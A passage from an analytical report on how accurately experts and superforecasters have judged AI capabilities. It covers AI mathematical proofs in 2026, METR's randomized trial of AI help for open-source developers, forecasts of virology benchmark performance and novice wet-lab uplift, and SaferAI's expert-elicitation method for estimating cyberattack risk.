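Superforecasters are not always the slowest group either. In February 2026 LEAP published forecasts of when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the Institute called superforecasters the most optimistic group on this question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gives a very different picture from that summary. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Institute announced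 that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled humans on the test. The 2028 forecast could still prove right, since it was for beating top humans rather than drawing level. Superforecasters are the task specialists here, though, and knowing the task may have helped them see sooner what AI could do with it.

### The autumn of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than the standard methods do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

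Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, recounts his forecasts for the conjecture in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was correct. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took months. His 2016 forecast was the most accurate, though he made it before anyone had a reason to think of AI. One person's recollections prove little, but these do not suggest that more information about the field improved his judgement.

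A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was announced the next month. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on 19 November where somebody asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things. The next morning he woke to the news that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof with Anthropic's models.

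Some of the surprises were about mathematics itself, not only AI. The work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to some power ω. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω is 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI proved on 24 November that ω is exactly 9/4. These colleagues knew the field as well as anyone, but decades of research on faster algorithms had led them to agree on a wrong answer.

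### How near is a proof about P versus NP?

The most famous problem still open in early December 2026 was whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

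Aaronson and Fortnow both study such questions professionally, believe that P ≠ NP, and accept that AI has proved remarkable theorems, but they disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he now felt in his bones, "for the first time ever," that a proof was not far off. Eight days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow repeated his old prediction that he would not see one in his lifetime "by man or machine".

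Their disagreement is partly about a result from the same week, that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the determinant likewise subtracts half of the products, while the permanent adds them all. There is a fast way to compute the determinant of even a very large table, but no one had found one for the permanent or proved that none exists.

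On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that no polynomial number of steps is enough if the only steps allowed are additions and multiplications. OpenAI released another proof the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), for some positive constant *c*. This eventually exceeds any polynomial *n*^*k*, which equals 2 to the power *k* log *n*, because (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of log *n*.

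In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains why he thinks this leaves P versus NP far out of reach. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so a limit on algebraic programs may not apply to them. For example, deciding whether a simple logical circuit can ever output "true" is as hard as any problem in NP, but the similar-sounding question of whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero is easy to answer by trying random numbers. To prove P ≠ NP, one must show that every conceivable efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and Fortnow sees no good approach to that.

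Aaronson bases his forecast more on the recent record. The matrix result proved that no algorithm can be faster than a certain limit, and he had never expected a proof of that kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If the matrix problem has been solved, a proof of P ≠ NP may come soon. But the matrix problem may instead have been much easier than he believed, in which case his sense of how hard these problems are is a poor guide to P versus NP as well.

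Fortnow's record is also some reason for caution about his forecast. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his informal proofs and checking it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years and that he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He makes an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. Moshkovitz, however, described the Unique Games proof as inventing "a completely new bizarre code". The Anthropic proof of VP ≠ VNP gives him more support because it adapts known methods, though it uses essentially none of the algebraic geometry that one well-known research programme had relied on to attack the problem.

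The best objection seems to come from a reader's comment on Fortnow's December post. The reader argues that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so being confident that it will fail is like being confident that people would fail for centuries. This objection depends on a further forecast about AI, while Fortnow's argument is almost entirely about the mathematics.

More publications are unlikely to settle this dispute, because both men have access to the same proofs and agree about what current systems have done. An organiser cannot usefully average their views, because neither gave a probability and "not far" has no date. Asking each for the chance of a computer-checked proof by, say, 2030, and for the chance of smaller results on the way, would show where they disagree. Fortnow names a suitable smaller result, the counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary logical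 circuits, which would be a major advance but a weaker statement than the usual route to P ≠ NP requires. Events might soon show who was right about the smaller results.

### Too few results, or too much change

A shortage of published work accounts for some of the early errors. In 2021 forecasters had almost nothing on MATH except two sets of low scores, and they did much better the following year. But they improved only on that test and over short periods. On later questions about Olympiad proofs and then open problems, they again underestimated how fast AI would progress, even though by 2025 they had far more research to read. The LEAP experts gave low odds to a prize problem weeks after AI had reached Olympiad gold, and Gasarch's last forecast came even later.

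The pace of change better explains these later errors, and it affected ratings as well as forecasts. Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50% in one release, so an expert rating that was accurate in the last week of June 2022 was about 43 points too low a week later. The superforecasters who missed Minerva made the same mistake. The OECD collected one set of numeracy ratings before that release and another after it, so combining them hides how much changed in between.

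Even an expert who reads everything may be behind, since companies do not publish their results immediately. One forecaster who entered both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament says he withdrew from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. In November 2026 Aaronson was virtually certain that AI companies were holding back important results on breaking codes, though he did not know exactly what the results were. Outside specialists can rate the systems that companies have described, but these may not be the best that exist.

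These causes need different remedies. If raters' knowledge is outdated, an organiser can send them the latest results just before they answer and print the date beside every rating. To learn about unpublished results, the organiser has to ask people inside the companies, who have a stake in the answer. Neither step would have helped the forecasters of 2021, who knew the current score but did not expect a jump. They needed to give more weight to the possibility that scores would jump.

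Rating present AI systems in mathematics has become easier in one respect, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid without an expert's help. But a list of 372 proofs doesn't show how many problems the system tried and failed to solve. Without that failure rate, someone who wants to know whether AI could prove a typical open conjecture in, say, graph theory would still have to ask a specialist.

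## Software development, where much research did not prevent error

Experts have mostly underestimated AI in mathematics, but in early 2025 they overestimated it in software development, even though few fields had more published tests or more widely used products. A large body of research therefore does not guarantee accurate ratings.

The evidence comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial measured how much AI helps a person rather than what AI can do alone, but employers and ministries often want to know about that help.

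### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

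Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up the longer ones. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR paid them $150 an hour.

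Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise when AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's study, the developers fixed the list of tasks before the coin toss, and METR compared how long the tasks took.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder. The developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others. To allow for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

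log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast without AI, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The effect of AI on completion time is then e^β − 1. Their estimate was 19%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.17. AI had made the developers slower.

### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was running, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table compares their average forecasts with the developers'.

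| | Change in completion time | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 points |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 43 points |
| Developers, after the tasks | −20% | 39 points |
| Measured result | +19% | |

Somebody who guessed that AI would make no difference would have been only 19 points off.

Rapid progress can't explain these errors, because the tools already existed. The question was also specific, unlike the one about the OECD's arithmetic test. METR gave the experts a description of the trial, a list of the projects, an introduction to the AI tools and a definition of the quantity to predict, with worked examples. It also offered to pay them for accurate predictions.

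The experts in machine learning predicted no better than the experts in economics. The two groups' average forecasts were almost the same, and both were wrong. The developers, who knew the work best, came closest, but like the experts they expected AI to save time.

More surprisingly, the developers still believed after they finished that AI had saved them time. A developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken with the other method, so experience doesn't give the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled judgement. The mistaken belief may also have prolonged the slowdown, since the developers could have stopped using AI whenever it wasn't helping. Some may have preferred AI because it made the work easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

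The developers' forecasts still contained useful information. Their predicted times correlated at about 0.6 with their actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, and the less help they expected, the more it slowed them. They could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they consistently overestimated how much it would help. An employer could have used their ratings to decide where to try AI first, but not to judge whether it would save time overall.

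### Passing a test and finishing the job

One of the best-known tests of AI programming, SWE-bench Verified, uses 500 real problems from open-source projects. The AI system proposes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. In early 2025 the best models solved 40% to 52% of the problems on their own. METR gives these scores as part of the reason the slowdown surprised its staff and other experts.

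Earlier trials with people also suggested a speedup. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. But this was a small, self-contained job, and the training data for Copilot's model probably included many similar programs.

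A change that passes automatic tests may still be unacceptable to the project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them where the changes came from. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

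In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to use, mostly because the model left out tests or documentation or ignored the project's formatting rules. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix an attempt, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The projects' own developers had taken about 78 minutes to do each task from scratch.

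If those estimates are right, missing documentation can't be the whole explanation, because repairing the AI's code should still have been quicker than writing new code. But the METR reviewers had a finished human version to compare with, while developers in the trial had to write the request, wait for the answer, read it and find the mistakes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and starting again by hand.

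The tests also don't measure how fast the person would be without AI, so a model would get the same score whether or not its user knew the task well. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who had to use an unfamiliar feature thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who looked after a very specialised part of a project, said that AI could not possibly do better there.

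METR published both of its reviews of AI-written code after the experts had made their forecasts, so the experts would have had to notice for themselves what the benchmarks left out. A general warning might not have been enough, because METR had told the developers in its recruitment material that benchmarks fail to measure how much AI speeds up real work, and they still expected to save 24% of their time.

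### Established for which question?

The trial is consistent with the OECD's claim that ratings are "more feasible" in established domains, since the experts had no trouble giving a number. But it is evidence against trusting a rating just because its field is heavily researched. Published tests make ratings more accurate only if the tests measure what the experts are asked to rate.

On that view, a domain is established for some questions and novel for others. An expert asked in early 2025 whether AI could write code that passes a project's tests could have looked up a good answer. Almost no one had studied whether AI would save time for a programmer who knew the project well. Becker and colleagues compared their trial with six earlier ones, and none had combined recent models, real tasks, experienced developers and an outcome fixed in advance. The many results on related questions may have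 made experts confident when "don't know" would have been a better answer.

Even "how much does AI speed up your work?" can mean more than one thing, as METR (2026) shows with an example. Suppose a programmer writes four documents and four code changes in a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents. The same eight jobs now take six hours, a speedup of 33% (8/6). If the programmer uses the two hours saved to make four more code changes, the day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 50% (12/8). Under simple assumptions, the value of the work rises by between 33% and 50%, depending on how useful the extra code is.

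The gap widens when AI makes some jobs take so little effort that people do them for little benefit. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, would have taken without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less.

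Employers may also want to know how AI affects the firm's total output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but that the firms' software output did not rise to match. Colleagues took longer to review the new code and asked for more revisions. An expert who correctly judged AI's effect on programmers' productivity could therefore still misjudge its effect on the firm's output.

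### A small trial of early tools

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, all four average forecasts in the table would have been more than 20 points too optimistic.

The result held up when Becker and colleagues measured time from screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports, and when they used other statistical models. But it applies to developers working on large projects they know well, using the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues stress that AI might have sped up the same developers on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

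More practice with AI might also have helped, although the evidence is limited. The only developer who reported over 50 hours' experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer realised he had misreported his experience and also had over 50 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the group's speedup to roughly zero.

### Developers who would not work without AI

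METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

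METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If many others did the same, the trial left out the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long each task had taken.

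The trial was meant to test people's beliefs about AI, but those beliefs now affected which people and tasks it included. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing people and tasks, and estimates a speedup of about 20% using assumptions that deliberately favour AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving people fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people holding back tasks but make recruitment even harder.

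Surveys are cheaper than trials, but they rely on the kind of judgement that the first trial found unreliable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. At the median, they reported working three times as fast and producing work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have been more realistic, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

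### AI coding by late 2026

The slowdown should not be read as describing current AI. By May 2026, coding agents could complete some projects that take people days or weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described further rapid gains that were becoming harder to measure.

Some specialists have underestimated this progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the length of the software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that the best model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best model then managed about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast was 24. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a new model reached an estimated 12 hours within two months, and that the forecast already looked much too low. The 12-hour estimate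 was very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

This is consistent with the trial, because experts can underestimate progress on tests and still overestimate the practical benefit of a given score. The gap between test scores and practical benefit may persist. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update found models weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Computers can't easily score that kind of work, so an expert rating AI's ability to do it will have fewer published results to go by and may rely on coding scores instead.

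## Virology and cyberattacks

The programmers in METR's first trial knew their projects well and had used AI tools. In the fields where governments worry most about misuse, few people have experience with both the work and AI. A virologist may not have followed the latest language models, and an AI researcher has probably never worked with viruses or broken into a company's network.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The Institute's summary gives no measure of how much the experts knew about AI.

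### Matching the best virologists

One of the Institute's questions was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 279 questions about practical problems in virology experiments and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, even experts answered only 21.1% of the 107 text-only questions correctly.

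Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the forecasts. METR (2026) also reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team by early 2026. A government that relied on the experts' forecasts of when AI would reach that level would have thought it had at least five years to prepare.

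The experts had specialised knowledge of virology and most of the superforecasters did not, yet both groups expected similar dates. A lack of such knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the error, and knowing the task seems to have made little difference to forecasts of when AI would be able to do it.

Ignorance of recent AI results is a better but incomplete explanation. The Institute wrote in a summary heading that experts "are underestimating current LLM capabilities" (LLM means large language model). That is slightly unfair, because the experts were predicting the date of a future event and o3's result came after they answered, so even someone who had read everything would have had to extrapolate. Still, someone who expects a result in five years or more when it is only months away has probably also misjudged existing systems.

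Some participants may have overestimated the virologists instead. "Matching the best experts" sounds like mastery of the subject, and anyone who assumed that specialists answer most of the questions correctly would have thought AI needed a much higher score than it did to match them. An organiser could prevent this by sending participants the human scores along with the latest AI results.

### Novices in a laboratory

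A model that can answer virologists' questions might also be able to teach a beginner. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks without a teacher on tasks that represent part of producing a virus.

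The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The trial was nearly over by then, because its organisers only approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. The table gives the median forecasts and the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial. The last column is the rate with AI divided by the rate without.

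| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Planners of the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups were too optimistic, the virologists most of all. The virologists' largest error was about the 76 people in the internet-only group, who had no AI. They expected about 23 of them to succeed, and the superforecasters expected six. Five succeeded. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is to learn because they have done it for so long.

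Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists were the least accurate, which is true of the success rates. But the virologists were arguably the most accurate about how much AI helps. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. Nine successes are too few to measure the effect directly, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, almost exactly the virologists' ratio. The comparison is rough, because no forecaster gave the ratio of the two medians as an answer. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 that includes every forecast ratio in the table. The trial is therefore clear evidence that people overrated the novices, but much weaker evidence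 that they overrated AI's relative contribution.

The planners had expected one of the three core tasks to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of each group completed it (68.8% with AI and 55.3% without). The other two tasks were much harder than the planners' expert consultations and pilot tests had suggested.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the novices without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. The novices with AI had seen it fail, while the others could only guess how it would perform. METR's programmers had kept believing that AI saved them time, but a delay is easier to overlook than a failed experiment.

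The result may have been disappointing because laboratory work depends on manual skills that no text can teach, or because the models were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that needed only a computer. Some failures that looked like clumsiness in the laboratory had started with a bad plan. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to how much current AI would help a beginner.

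Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the respondents again after they had learned the results. These respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a spread of about one person in a group of 77, even though the original result came from only four people. Learning the result and seeing one another's forecasts had produced a consensus that allowed very little for better models. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right, respondents who had been too optimistic about AI may since have become too pessimistic.

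The setting also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level on work done at a computer. An expert asked whether AI helps novices with biology could therefore correctly answer yes or no, depending on whether the work is done at a computer or in a laboratory.

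Trials like this will probably remain rare, so governments will have to keep asking experts about most questions of misuse. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the virology test. The trial took a team of four more than a year, during which AI companies released four new frontier models.

### When the "if" comes true

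The Institute's study relied on conditional forecasts, in which experts estimate how large a risk would be if AI could do a certain thing. Such forecasts are attractive because the experts don't need to know whether AI can do it yet. Someone else can check that later and then use the experts' estimate.

By that logic, the estimated risk of an epidemic should have risen fivefold in April 2025, when AI matched the best virologists. But several months later, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028, and the median answer was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline.

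This comparison is imperfect because the panel was different and the second definition also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have heard about o3, and others may have been counting on safeguards, which the experts in the first study thought could cancel most of the added risk. A capability may also look more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it arrives and nothing terrible happens. Whatever the reason, we can't assume that people who say "if X, then 1.5%" will still say 1.5% once X is true.

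Estimates also varied widely around the median. The middle half of respondents put the risk between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold difference. Those who had predicted the trial best still differed, from 0.01% to 0.725%. They had been right about novices in a laboratory but did not agree on the risk of an epidemic, which also depends on who would want to cause one and what would stop them.

### From a hacking puzzle to a crime

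SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to measure AI risks, has built a method based on conditional questions and applied it to cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions. The time the fastest human team needed to solve each puzzle gives a rough measure of its difficulty.

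The experts considered a criminal group that attacks a large American company. The attack has several stages, from deceiving an employee by email to stealing data or collecting a ransom. To keep the exercise short, the experts rated only one stage, creating and installing malicious software. Murray and colleagues told them that without AI the group would succeed 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters.

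The experts then looked at five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each, they estimated how likely the criminal group would be to succeed if this were the hardest puzzle its language model could solve. Connecting the five estimates gives a curve that relates puzzle difficulty to the group's chance of success. When a new model comes out, an organiser can run it on Cybench and place it on the curve without consulting the experts again.

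The method is meant to measure the AI's ability with a test so that experts only have to judge the crime, but the experts still need to know something about AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the full version, defines the "hardest" puzzle as one that the model solves more than nine times in ten, along with all the easier ones, while usually failing on anything harder. Experts then have to infer what else such a model could do, because real attacks don't consist of competition puzzles. A security specialist who has never worked with language models has little basis for that inference.

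Real models don't have such a neat limit either. In one evaluation that the pilot cites, no model solved a puzzle that took people more than 11 minutes. In another, which used different software around the models, some of the same models reliably solved most puzzles that took people up to 32 minutes. A model's place on the curve therefore depends partly on how evaluators test it.

### The four steps in practice

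The pilot followed the IDEA protocol, and each puzzle took 15 minutes. In the "investigate" step, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description of the puzzle and enter an estimate with a short reason. They then discussed one another's estimates with a moderator for five minutes. In the "estimate" step, they had two and a half minutes to revise their numbers. Murray and colleagues then averaged the revised estimates.

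They left out the protocol's weighting by performance on calibration questions. In the full method, experts do some simple calibration exercises as practice, but their answers still count equally when combined. Equal weighting is understandable with so few experts, but it means the result doesn't account for whether an expert has ever been right about such things.

The full method also asks for more than a single number. For every combination of puzzle and question, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The questions cover how many groups would attack, how often they would try, whether each stage would succeed and how much damage would follow. Multiplying these gives the expected harm per year:

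harm = groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success

As a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each made five attempts a year, succeeded 10% of the time and caused $1 million of damage per success, they would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised the attempts to eight and the success rate to 15%, the damage would be $120 million. Because these two fairly modest increases more than double the damage, similarly modest errors in the experts' estimates could more than double the predicted damage.

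### How far the experts disagreed

Murray and colleagues invited 20 people to the pilot for their knowledge of both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left halfway, so seven answered every question. The organisers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. If both were among the seven, the final figures come from five people.

The experts thought the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, their estimates ranged from 40% to 65%, an increase of 15 to 40 percentage points. Murray and colleagues describe the divergence between experts as large.

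The narrower range of answers for the weaker models may reflect the 25% baseline that every expert was given, rather than knowledge. An expert who thinks a model adds little will stay close to the baseline. If the organisers had set it at 40%, the answers might have clustered just above that instead.

The wider range matters more when an attack has several stages, because the method multiplies their probabilities. If an attack had five stages, each as uncertain as this one, an expert who always answered 40% would give the whole attack a 1% chance of success (0.4⁵), while one who always answered 65% would give it 12% (0.65⁵). The full method runs the calculation many times, each time using one randomly chosen expert's answers for every stage, so the final distribution shows the gap between consistently optimistic and consistently pessimistic experts.

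Researchers can't directly measure which of them is closer, because they can't watch criminal groups use models with known Cybench scores and count how often the groups fail. Murray and colleagues acknowledge having too little data on actual harm from AI to validate such estimates, and suggest a looser check. If the method predicted ten times as much damage as before and yearly losses did not change, something in the method would have to be wrong. But researchers still wouldn't know which of the dozens of estimates was wrong.

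They also tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert. They asked him to check twelve probabilities for an attack without AI, after secretly replacing three of them and the reasoning behind them with false ones. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and an attack without AI, where past incidents can guide estimates. It also tested only whether he could notice bad estimates, which is easier than producing good ones.

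The laboratory trial is the nearest thing to an outside check. Its forecasters also had to reason from AI's test scores to its effect on people doing real work, and they predicted far more successes than occurred. If cyber experts make the same mistake, their estimate of 40% to 65% is too high. The comparison is limited, however, because criminal hackers are not novices and do most of their work at a computer, where the evidence from biology suggests that language models help much more than at the lab bench.

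### Experts in two fields at once

For the full method, Murray and colleagues look for people who know both AI and the kind of harm in question, which they call "a rare combination of expertise". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method. One of its models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller firms, has ten factors and five levels of AI ability for each, so every expert must make 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of four numbers, so an expert must give 200 numbers in the first round alone. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. The organisers used a convenience sample of nine experts, chosen because they were available.

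Demand for such people is likely to grow. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act requires developers who sign it to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code doesn't define them. Their paper came from a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. One popular technique links the stages of an attack in a network of probabilities, and they list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts in the field as one of the obstacles to it.

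The case for requiring both kinds of knowledge rests mostly on logic. To answer SaferAI's question, an expert must use the puzzle a model can solve to work out what else the model could do, and then work out what a criminal could do with it. Someone who knows only one field has to guess at one of these steps. The argument is good, but the pilot can't confirm it because the organisers invited only people with both kinds of knowledge, with no comparison group. The pilot does show that such people can still disagree widely and that some can misread the question.

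The laboratory trial suggests that raters also need to know how capable the users are. The virologists knew the work but still badly misjudged what beginners could do. Someone who teaches first-year students might have done better. For cybercrime, the equivalent might be an investigator who has seen how often criminal groups bungle attacks, even one who knows little about AI.

One way around the shortage is to ask a larger and more varied group. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10% chance of causing, within five years, a catastrophe such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies,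 and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. A large panel is useful for finding out which risks experts worry about most, but it doesn't supply the detailed knowledge needed to say how much a particular model would help a particular kind of attacker.

### Forecasters as substitutes

Professional forecasters are easier to recruit than people with two specialities, and SaferAI already uses them. They supplied the 25% baseline in its pilot, and in its full method superforecasters question the experts about their reasoning during the discussion.

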